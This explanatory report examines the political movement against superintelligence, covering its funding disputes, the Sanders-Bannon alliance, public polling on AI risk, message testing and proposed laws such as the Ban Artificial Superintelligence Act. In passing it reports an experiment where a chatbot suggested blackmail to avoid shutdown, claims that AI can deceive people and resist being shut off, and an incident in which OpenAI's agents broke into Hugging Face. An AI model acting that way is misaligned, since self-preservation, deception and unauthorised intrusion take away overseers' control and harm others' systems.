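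ControlAI, a British non-profit, pays popular video makers to explain the danger of superintelligence to people who wouldn't join a campaign. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, all the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total, while one paid collaboration had 1.6 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation works mainly on lawmakers in Washington, where it argues for regulating AI rather than halting it. The Alliance for Secure AI, led by the former Tea Party organizer Brendan Steinhauser, has a similar aim but more conservative contacts. The head of its advocacy arm convinced an evangelical pastor in Austin of AI's dangers, and the pastor then spoke about them at other churches.

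Much of the money comes from a few sources. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to do the most good, and its donors have paid for a great deal of AI safety work. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds. The New York Times found that PauseAI has some funding from effective altruists and that the Alliance's advocacy arm has received donations from people with ties to the movement. Humans in Control, a group founded in January, wants an international agreement not to build uncontrollable AI and says AI should "help people, not replace them". Humans in Control (2026) publicly appealed for donors on the Effective Altruism Forum.

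Others disclose less. Public First Action, which funds campaigns for candidates who favour AI safeguards, had given political committees at least $5.5 million from donors it won't name, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. Some groups on the other side also hide their donors, but Transformer found that, of these groups, only Public First Action was then passing such money to committees that normally have to name their donors. This is legal, but it looks bad for an organization that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its first priority.

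### Is Humans First a front?

The most serious accusation about money concerns Humans First. In March 2026 the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argued in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* that it was astroturf, meaning a campaign that an organization has manufactured to look like a spontaneous movement of ordinary people. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared the article in a post viewed more than 21 million times. Musk called it "troubling".

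Schachtel's best evidence was Humans First's incorporation in California. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who signed the incorporation papers, both worked at the Center for AI Safety, which Schachtel said had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. The group's website didn't mention either man. Schachtel concluded that effective altruists had built a "censorship vehicle" and recruited Allen to make it look conservative.

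The facts about the group's origin are correct. Jeremy Ornstein, one of its organizers, confirmed in NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* that the Center for AI Safety had incubated it and given it a startup loan. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* also reported that Zhang and Agarwal incorporated what became Humans First. Several months later, Kremer told Transformer that the group hadn't repaid the loan and declined to say how large it was.

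She denies being anyone's puppet. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz, that he hadn't given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, and that the two organizations had separated by the time she joined. But Open Philanthropy gave the center more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024, so his money could have indirectly helped fund the loan, which would be awkward for a group that denounces "Big Tech billionaires".

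Allen denied that anyone had "head-hunted and stooged" him. He had been attacking transhumanism on Bannon's programme for years, and he says he discussed founding the group with the center's leaders in the summer of 2025. The center replied that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better".

None of this reporting shows that donors write the group's message, let alone that its purpose is censorship. Bannon and Miller publicly support the policies it has promoted, such as vetting frontier models before release. The April split also makes outside control look less likely. Kremer said that conservatives and progressives talk to their supporters too differently to share an organization, though Transformer attributed the split in significant part to criticism from the right. Allen left because he wanted the group to stay non-partisan.

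Schachtel treated the split as proof that he had been right. He had earlier called the group's bipartisanship a disguise, and in The Dossier he called Kremer "window dressing". If both the presence of progressive members and their departure are evidence of a plot, it's hard to see how Humans First could clear itself except by publishing the terms of the loan and a list of donors, which would be sensible.

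Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) added in July that a chapter of the Illinois Green Party had organized one of the group's protests, and that several others had drawn few people. But Humans First had invited local groups to sign themselves up for its day of protest, so the Green chapter's involvement may show only that Greens dislike data centres. Transformer's reporter visited one of these protests, in New Jersey, and found more than 30 people protesting in wildfire smoke and heavy rain. Residents had already been fighting that data centre, and hardly any of the protesters she spoke to knew more about Humans First than its name. A national group had adopted the cause of real local opponents, so the protest was neither astroturf nor the mass conservative movement that Humans First advertises.

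Almost everyone reporting on this has a stake in it. Schachtel advises Innovation Council Action, which supports the Trump administration's AI policy and doesn't disclose its donors either. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving. Readers don't have to trust either source on the most important facts, the incubation and the loan, because Humans First's own organizers admit both.

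Irreplaceable, a newer group, may raise the same question. It launched in August 2026 with veterans of the climate movement and recruited organizers at $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts in October. Protos' *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* reported that Ornstein works for both Irreplaceable and the Center for AI Safety, and that Irreplaceable names no donors. If the group wants people to regard it as a student movement, it would be wise to disclose its funders before someone else does.

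### Warnings from inside the laboratories

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic because he believed it was building something that could "kill us all by the end of the decade". His resignation made it harder for critics to dismiss the coalition as people who didn't understand the technology. The American Conservative reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic and stayed in his job, called Coxon "correct" and put the chance of human extinction above 10 percent.

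A few days later Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" and called for companies to cooperate voluntarily and for governments to regulate. He warned of economic disruption, cyber and biological attacks, and a complete loss of control. Altman and Musk supported the idea, as did nearly 1,400 other employees of frontier AI companies.

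Coxon resigned from a lucrative job, which is good evidence that he means what he says, but not that he has the odds right. Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement about something that has never happened. Amodei's motives are easier to question, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and a slowdown might benefit a leading AI company. Still, he was asking for limits on his own product, and his essay made it much harder to claim that only outsiders were worried.

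Bannon criticized the executives instead of welcoming them as allies. He told Axios that "the Oligarchs" now had to admit they had always lied about how dangerous it was to race ahead without limits. A safety researcher might cite Amodei's essay to support a claim about machines, but Bannon reads it as a confession and as evidence that people like Amodei shouldn't be in charge of anything so dangerous. Amodei also asked only for a slower pace, which is much less than a ban on superintelligence and does little for someone whose job a current system could already do.

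Trump responded on 14 September by calling the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX". The American Conservative wrote that the White House and its allies were trying out effective altruism as an "internal boogeyman" to explain away all such worries. Schachtel had made this charge against one small group, and it was now being used as a reply to the whole movement.

### Sanders and Bannon at the Pro-Human Assembly

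The next day nearly 300 people filled a Washington ballroom for the institute's Pro-Human Assembly. Coxon and Weingarten were due to speak, as were the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, and Megan Garcia, whose son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. Bannon spoke directly after Sanders.

They agreed that the people running the AI companies were to blame. Bannon said that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", language similar to Sanders's own. Sanders called regulating AI "as American as apple pie" and challenged the companies' chief executives to stop funding campaigns against candidates who want strict limits.

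Sanders and Bannon proposed conflicting remedies. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping, China's president, to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Bannon wanted to "quarantine every aspect of the ecosystem of artificial intelligence" from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to regulation at home (Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*). A treaty would require each country to let the other closely inspect what it was building, which is nearly the opposite of a quarantine. The US could conceivably use Bannon's restrictions on chips to push China into signing Sanders's treaty, but neither man proposed that.

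They also disagreed about who should act in Washington. Sanders was about to introduce his bill in Congress, while Bannon thought Congress would take too long and said "This is going to have to be executive action" (Stan (2026), in *"Hit the brakes": Sanders and Bannon unite on AI*). Sanders's treaty and Bannon's executive action both depended on Trump, who had just called the danger a hoax. Sanders also called the president's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing", which probably made Trump less likely to cooperate.

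The disagreement may matter less for narrower measures. The United States can't adopt both a treaty and a quarantine, but Sanders, Bannon and Garcia could all support a law on children's chatbots without agreeing on China. The coalition is therefore better placed to win rules for today's products than to achieve the institute's original aim of stopping superintelligence.

### Should safety advocates work with populists?

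The main argument for the alliance is that experts have achieved little alone. For about a decade, donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading elite institutions to take extinction risk seriously. Yet the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who work on AI safety, found that the public ranks that risk below job losses and damage to relationships. Sneha Revanur, who founded the advocacy group Encode at 15, argues in an interview with Qureshi (2026) that political advocacy is among the most neglected ways to make AI go well. Weingarten told Nguyen that her union could perhaps have pushed alone for child safety, but that lawmakers get nervous when churches and political opponents ask for the same thing.

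*Can we use the populist sentiment as a force for good?*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares such alliances to Alexei Navalny's work with white supremacists against Vladimir Putin. The post attracted no comments, so it is weak evidence of what the movement thinks. The comparison also suggests a serious drawback to such alliances, since Navalny's nationalist associations damaged his reputation for years.

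Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that money flowing into opposing camps has led policymakers to treat AI safety as something to embrace or resist, while harms to civil rights get too little attention. The American Conservative expects a similar divide between the parties by 2028, with Republicans wholly in favour of AI and Democrats sceptical. An alliance that includes Bannon and Hawley ought to slow this polarization, since it makes scepticism about AI respectable on the right. The effect would be weaker if each party's supporters ended up in separate organizations, as Humans First's supporters have.

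Popular messages can also distort the evidence. Drew Spartz, who makes videos about AI safety, described one about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views. The new title wasn't a lie, but most of those viewers probably came away thinking the experiment was about murder. Doing this often would undermine a movement that asks people to trust scientists.

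Allies may also want laws that some of their partners would hate. Spitfire News attended a Humans First meeting in Manhattan in March, where nearly everyone raised a hand when asked whether they feared mass surveillance. The group then supported a Florida bill that would require a parent's permission for children to have accounts with companion chatbots. Enforcing it would probably mean checking the ages of adults as well as children. The organizers mentioned the bill only briefly, during questions.

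Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticized its safety practices, has nearly the opposite worry. He thinks many people in AI safety are too close to the AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would seriously hurt them. Populists are unlikely to have that problem, and the strongest reason to work with them may be that they aren't hoping to be hired by companies such as Anthropic.

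### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026 a man opposed to AI threw a Molotov cocktail at the front gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Industry figures including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, blamed inflammatory rhetoric from "doomers". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, a Substack account in the alleged attacker's name had posted about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

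That is a reason to take Lehane's charge seriously, but it doesn't show that the book caused the attack. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to agree on a halt, and burning one executive's gate does nothing to achieve that, since his company and its competitors would carry on. PauseAI requires its protests to be peaceful. If frightening claims about AI are to blame, Altman shares some of the blame, since he was making such claims before he helped found OpenAI.

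Campaigners still have a responsibility here that Altman's critics shouldn't dismiss. Anyone who tells millions of people that a handful of named executives may kill their children should expect a few listeners to be looking for an excuse to hurt someone.

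## What does the public think, and which kind of replacement worries it?

Pollsters have been asking the public about AI for years, though Sanders and Bannon both complain that nobody has. About half of Americans now say they are more worried than hopeful about it. It is harder to tell which kind of replacement worries people most, or how much they would give up to prevent it.

### The poll behind the statement

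The Future of Life Institute released a poll with its statement in October 2025. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October, by text message and through an online panel. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) gives a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", the pollsters' term for superintelligence. They also read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

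According to Transformer, 30% then said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34% said that developers should first confirm they can control it and make it safe. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that only 5% wanted superhuman AI "as quickly as possible". Max Tegmark claimed in Hardin's press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5%, including people who weren't sure and the roughly 11% who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes.

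The campaign has a majority only if it counts the 34% who would accept a superintelligence if somebody showed that it was safe. A person who objects to replacement on principle would presumably have chosen "never", as 30% did. So at most about three in ten Americans seem to hold that view, and probably fewer, since some of the 30% may doubt that anyone could make such a machine safe.

### What other pollsters find

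In late June, Pew Research Center asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them feel (*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). Fifty-two percent were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021, and most of the rise came by 2023. Among adults under 30, however, it has kept climbing, from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

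Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports that 49% of more than 10,000 Americans surveyed between April and August 2025 expected AI to have a negative effect on the world, while 18% expected a positive one. Quinnipiac University found a closer split in April 2025, when 44% thought AI would do more harm than good and 38% thought the opposite. None of these questions mentioned superintelligence, so the results support the institute's account of the public mood but can't confirm its figures on a ban.

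### Jobs, relationships, control and extinction

In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans from that August. The table compares both with the institute's poll. Its last column gives the share who called each risk a good reason not to develop advanced AI, which is not quite the same as being worried about that risk.

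| What AI might replace | Seismic, five countries | Reuters/Ipsos, US | The institute's poll, US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 57% | 71% | 61% (mass unemployment) |
| Relationships | 60% | about two-thirds | not reported |
| Authority | around 60% (loss of control) | not reported | 65% (replaced decision-making), 66% (uncontrollable systems) |
| Humanity itself | not reported | not reported | 66% (extinction) |

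The differences within each column are small. Mass unemployment is slightly lower in the last column, but pollsters asked about it in connection with "expert-level AI", which is less capable and which people minded less. Most people worry about nearly everything when pollsters let them rate each worry separately.

The ranking becomes much clearer when people have to choose. In October 2025 Seismic tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults, three on each of six topics: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition in mind. Jobs came first, children also did very well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, who still ranked it fourth.

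This contradicts the institute's poll less than it appears to. Someone can think extinction is an excellent reason not to build a machine and still be more likely to contact a politician about a chatbot their child uses. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) suggest a reason in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. Their American respondents thought existential risks would be about as serious as present harms if they happened, but much less likely.

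Both rankings also depend on a list that the respondents didn't write. When Civiqs let people explain in their own words why AI was unsafe, they mainly mentioned inaccurate information, malicious users, and too little control and regulation. The last of these is close to what Bannon and Sanders say, but replacement in the other senses isn't among the main answers. However, the question was about safety, so people had little reason to mention work.

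Pew asked more specifically about work. In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, and only 5% expected more. Those who expected fewer jobs didn't necessarily expect to lose their own. A Clearer Thinking study of 16 separate worries about AI found people more concerned about society than about their own lives.

### How the wording changes the answer

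In March 2025 the polling company YouGov found that 37% of Americans were concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Six months later, 66% of the institute's respondents called "potential extinction of humanity" a good reason not to develop superhuman AI. Fear of extinction is unlikely to have nearly doubled in that time. YouGov asked whether people were worried about extinction, while the institute's pollsters asked whether the risk was a good reason not to develop the technology. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely can consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the second. The institute's respondents had also just read about machines far more capable than those most people associate with "AI".

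Another 23% of the institute's respondents called extinction a *bad* reason not to build superhuman AI. A few of them may agree with Sutton, but many more probably misread the scale and meant that extinction would be bad. If so, the result understates concern.

Questions about a ban vary just as much. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis et al., 2025) reports that 63% of Americans supported banning smarter-than-human AI in 2023. Only 30% chose "never" in the institute's poll, so a campaigner could truthfully report either majority or minority support for a ban. The most likely explanation for the gap is that people who want developers to wait for proof of safety will support a ban if a poll offers no middle option. The 30% and the 34% together make 64%, almost the same as the 2023 figure.

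### How firm is the opposition?

Opposing a technology that doesn't exist yet is easy because nobody has to give up anything, such as a cancer treatment, to do so. People who oppose superintelligence in the abstract may feel differently when it offers them something. In the institute's poll, 67% called solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build superhuman AI and 66% called losing control of it a good reason not to, so at least about a third of respondents must have said both.

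Among people who work in AI, slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% also supported *unrestricted* development. At least a few must have supported both, which is hard to reconcile. This probably reflects a tendency to agree with whatever a pollster suggests, so the 64% of all adults who supported an "immediate pause" should also be treated with caution.

People also change their minds easily when they hear the other side. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, people estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe before and after reading an argument about the danger. When counterarguments appeared below the argument, people were much more likely to lower their estimates than to raise them, though they often called the argument fairly compelling. When the researchers removed the counterarguments, the estimates rose overall. In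 a political fight over a ban, AI companies would make sure voters heard the counterarguments.

The best evidence that support is shallow is how few people act on it. For *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about AI and automation in October and November 2024. They offered everyone a choice of three real petitions on Change.org. Almost 43% said they intended to sign one, but only around 3% did. The link came at the end of the survey, so some people may have skipped it because they wanted to finish. Still, a campaign that needs people to ring their senators requires much more effort from them than signing an online petition does.

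There is also some evidence that public opinion on AI is firm. Brookings points to a lack of long-running data, but Pew has asked its main question since 2021, and the share more concerned than excited has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023, even as millions of people started using chatbots. In spring 2025, 80% of Americans told Gallup that the government should keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules.

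AI may also be moving up the public's list of problems. In Seismic's June 2025 survey, it ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. A year later, the research firm Public First polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* reports that just over a third put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, placing it ahead of immigration. The surveys covered different countries and asked different questions, so they can't establish that concern rose, and people who rank AI as a concern may not vote on it.

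All this suggests that Americans hold a fairly settled preference for caution and a much less settled one for prohibition.

### Sex, party, education and religion

Women are more cautious than men about superhuman AI. In the institute's poll, women made up 55% of those who wanted it never built or built only once shown to be safe, and men made up 66% of those happy for companies to proceed. Assuming 51% of American adults are women, about 69% of women and 59% of men were in the cautious group, while about 22% of men and 11% of women would let companies proceed.

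Opinion doesn't split sharply by party. Bryson Gillette found that the cautious group had much the same political views as adults overall, although those happy to proceed leaned Republican. In another poll that the Future of Life Institute publicized that month, nearly 70% of all voters and 70% of Republicans called oversight of AI companies extremely or very important. Bannon's call for controls is therefore consistent with Republican opinion. He may differ more from Republican voters on who should be in charge, since the institute's respondents most often chose international scientific organizations to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, with national regulators close behind.

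College graduates were about as cautious as everyone else. Knowledge of AI seemed to matter more. The cautious group included 72% of those who scored well on a quiz about AI's abilities and 49% of those who scored badly. The institute presents this as a sign that informed people want tighter safeguards. But the answers counted as correct included the claims that AI can already deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down. People who believe these claims are likely to be more worried, so the score partly measures worry. Self-described experts were more willing than others to let development continue.

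Most religious surveys cover AI in the church rather than superintelligence. Lifeway Research questioned 1,200 Protestant churchgoers online in September 2025, and Christianity Daily reports that 61% were concerned about AI's influence on Christianity. The figure was 67% among those with evangelical beliefs and 55% among the rest. Of all respondents, 44% were in favour of pastors using AI to help prepare sermons and 43% were against.

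Christians' views of AI are mixed, however. The research company Barna sorted Americans by how much opportunity and how much risk they saw in AI. Its *Christians View AI as a Gift—and a Threat* reports that practising Christians were more likely to see a lot of both than people of no faith, only 7% of whom did. In Christian Daily's *Most pastors, practicing Christians worry about AI replacing God*, Barna's head of research says that Christians report trusting AI with their spiritual growth, while large majorities worry about it misinterpreting scripture or "replacing God". He found this confounding, though many people are uneasy about things they use every day.

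Resistance to AI in intimate matters extends well beyond the churches. In a 2025 Pew survey of about 5,000 Americans, 73% wanted AI to play no role in advising people about their faith in God, according to Church Times' *Most Americans in survey reject AI in matters of heart and soul* (2025). Respondents also opposed using it to form relationships or decide how to govern the country, but largely welcomed it for forecasting the weather and tackling fraud. Much like Bovard, they seem to distinguish between a tool that assists people and a substitute for their judgement or company.

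### Other countries

Americans are unusually worried about AI. In Pew's 2025 international survey, about half of American adults were more concerned than excited about it, and only Italy matched that level, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The share was 16% in South Korea and 19% in India.

But India looks very different in GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), which covers Generation Z, people now in their teens and twenties. 40% of young Indians called the dangers of AI "very serious", the same share as in the United States and higher than in any other country surveyed. In China, only about 13% did. The surveys cover different age groups, but their questions probably matter too. Pew asks people to weigh hope against worry, while GlobeScan asks only about danger. A young engineer in Bengaluru may think AI is very dangerous and still be more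 excited than concerned, because she expects it to improve her life.

The same distinction may partly explain a broader pattern. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, finds that people in China and India are often more optimistic about AI than people in the United States and Britain. They might still support restrictions, but a campaign built on American anxiety might not persuade them, which would be a problem for anyone who wants a treaty with China.

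### Testing the messages

Critics of the AI safety movement have long argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines about existential risk, five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, five about AI's benefits, or, in the control group, none.

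The headlines about existential risk raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 points in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. That effect disappeared in the larger third experiment.

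So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people stop caring about jobs, which is good news for a coalition whose members campaign on both. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, points out that the experiments don't settle whether stories of catastrophe distract institutions. A senator's staff have limited time, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both research into loss of control and help for laid-off translators.

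Before asking about policy, Battiston and colleagues showed some participants an invented politician's statement that AI and automation would destroy jobs and worsen working conditions, and that the government should protect workers. Others read an optimistic statement, a balanced one or none. Among those who read none, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

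But the pessimistic statement didn't make people more willing to sign a petition, and the other two reduced their willingness by 3 to 3.5 points. When the researchers surveyed 2,991 participants again about two months later, the effects on policy preferences had vanished. Seismic's respondents had picked jobs as the subject most likely to make them act. People may be poor judges of what would make them act, or a single statement from an imaginary politician may be too weak a test. A message that people hear for months from their own union or pastor could well have a larger effect.

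Campaigners have also tried combining the themes. In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious played messages about AI risk to groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs, harm to children and "dehumanization", then describing how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and then turning to future catastrophes. Engagious says this order worked with both sexes and both ideologies. Focus groups are small and this test had no control group, so it can't show how many minds the story would change. But it does suggest that people can take loss of control seriously more easily when there is a real incident to point to.

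Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on religious messages. Researchers could fairly easily run one by telling some churchgoers that superintelligence threatens their jobs and others that it usurps a responsibility God gave to humans, then comparing how many in each group sign a petition. Until someone does, the claim that churches are especially good at persuading people about AI rests mostly on campaigners' experience.

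## What has the opposition changed in law and elections?

Opponents of superintelligence have so far been better at blocking federal legislation than at getting it passed. By early December 2026 Congress had enacted none of their main proposals, but in 2025 it twice refused to stop the states from regulating AI.

### The fight over state laws

Preemption is when a federal law or order stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. Many AI companies want it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Their critics resist it because the states have passed many AI laws and Congress has passed very few.

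In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill. In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied a similar measure to federal broadband money. Hawley, Bannon and 17 Republican governors opposed the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, agreed to a five-year compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

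Senators opposed the moratorium less strongly than the margin suggests. It was bound to lose once Blackburn withdrew her support, and even Cruz voted to remove it. But the populists had helped deprive the industry of the few Republican votes it needed.

Supporters of preemption tried again that September with a House bill for a temporary moratorium, which got no further than committee (Congress Docket, *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*). Republican leaders then considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Faith leaders objected in a letter to congressional leaders on 24 November, writing, "We do not fear AI, but neither do we worship it" (ARI, 2025). The signatories included more than a dozen rabbis, Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals, Mat Staver of the conservative legal group Liberty Counsel,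 and Michael Toscano.

The faith leaders argued that the people closest to a community are often best placed to judge its needs, an argument similar to the Catholic principle of subsidiarity. They also wanted a strong federal law to protect children, families and workers, as long as states could go further. They didn't mention superintelligence. Congress left preemption of state laws out of the defence bill, but the faith leaders can claim only part of the credit because many governors and state attorneys general had also objected.

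Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws his administration considered too burdensome. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so this one works mainly as a threat. Six days later senators introduced a bill to deny the order federal funds. AIP's *States’ Right to Regulate AI Act of 2025* lists nine Democratic co-sponsors, one independent and no Republicans. Republican senators seem to have found it easier to vote against a moratorium than to oppose Trump directly.

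There was still no federal framework after the November 2026 elections, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours light regulation. It reports that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills over their last two sessions, and warns that a law passed in Colorado or New York could become national regulation in practice. The complaint is fair, because a company can't easily train one model for New York and another for Texas. The obvious remedy is a good federal law, but in 2025 the industry's allies were asking for a moratorium on state laws without one. House Republicans have since moved somewhat toward a federal law. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Rep. Obernolte's office begins with a title on governing frontier AI, and defines "catastrophic risk" and the independent organizations that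 would verify what developers do.

### Testing, job losses and personhood

Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 29 September 2025 that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI systems. Developers who broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, according to Congress Docket. The bill defines artificial superintelligence, according to Quiver Quantitative's summary, as AI that can surpass human cognitive abilities and potentially operate beyond human oversight.

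The bill would give the energy secretary 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight. It also calls for the department to propose ways to manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization", according to the text on Congress.wiki. Nationalization is a remarkable option for a Republican senator to include, but it follows from Hawley's view that a few companies shouldn't hold so much power. BillTrack50 lists no action since the Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced. Blackburn has included an Energy Department testing programme of the same name in a broader proposal that also covers companion chatbots, according to a summary from her office.

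Hawley worked with another Democrat, Mark Warner, on a bill about jobs. Their November 2025 bill would require large companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department any layoffs caused by AI and any jobs left unfilled because of it. The unfilled jobs matter most, since the payroll studies suggest that firms have mainly hired fewer beginners. But a manager may not know why a job stayed unfilled, or may blame AI for a cut that the firm would have made anyway.

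Idaho, North Dakota and Utah passed laws between 2022 and 2024 that deny legal personhood to AI, and an Ohio legislator proposed in 2025 to bar AI systems from marrying or serving as company directors. The three laws are older than the present coalition, so it can't take credit for them. The laws make it harder for a company to blame its software for a harm, but they don't stop anyone from replacing employees with AI.

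The replacement argument appears most plainly in a bill on data centres. In March 2026 Sanders proposed a moratorium on building new ones, which would last until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) include Musk's prediction that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and Amodei's forecast about entry-level work. Sanders was using data centres, the one part of the industry that the public can easily see, as leverage over the rest.

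### How a ban on superintelligence would work

Sanders announced a more direct measure, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas on 3 September 2026. His announcement cited the Hugging Face attack, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Sanders and Casar's first summary covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. They had dropped "match" by the time they introduced the bill on 23 September. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance across most domains. The new wording is closer to the usual meaning of superintelligence.

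The bill has two further categories, with different rules for each.

| What the bill covers | How the government would identify it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | It exceeds human performance in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity | A permanent ban, and supervised destruction of any that exists |
| Systems with a "precursor" trait | It has any one of six traits, such as the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions | Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy it |
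| Advanced AI | Its training took at least 10^25 computing operations | A pause, then federal charters and approval before release |

The limit on training is the easiest to enforce, because a company can count operations before it knows what a system can do. The European Union uses the same figure to identify models that may pose systemic risks. The limit is fairly low by now, since independent estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, above it. It is also a rough guide to danger, because as training becomes more efficient, a developer could build a more capable system without exceeding it.

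Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would begin at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before building a system and get approval before releasing it. A person who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Because a Cabinet department answers to the president, a president who thought the danger was a hoax could appoint a secretary who agreed, and one who wanted the pause to last could leave the department's posts empty.

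The most serious criticism concerns the precursor traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that they include any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the first one listed is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors stated in their press release that current models can already automate such research and hack into computers, so by their own account the bill would outlaw systems that leading laboratories use today. The criminal penalties cover reckless as well as deliberate violations.

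Sanders and Casar could defend a rule about precursors in principle. Governments control enriched uranium as well as finished bombs, because intervening after somebody has a bomb would be too late. But uranium is easy to define, while nearly any improvement in a general-purpose system "could lead to" something more capable. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. A shorter list, with a measurable threshold for each trait, would fit that intention much better.

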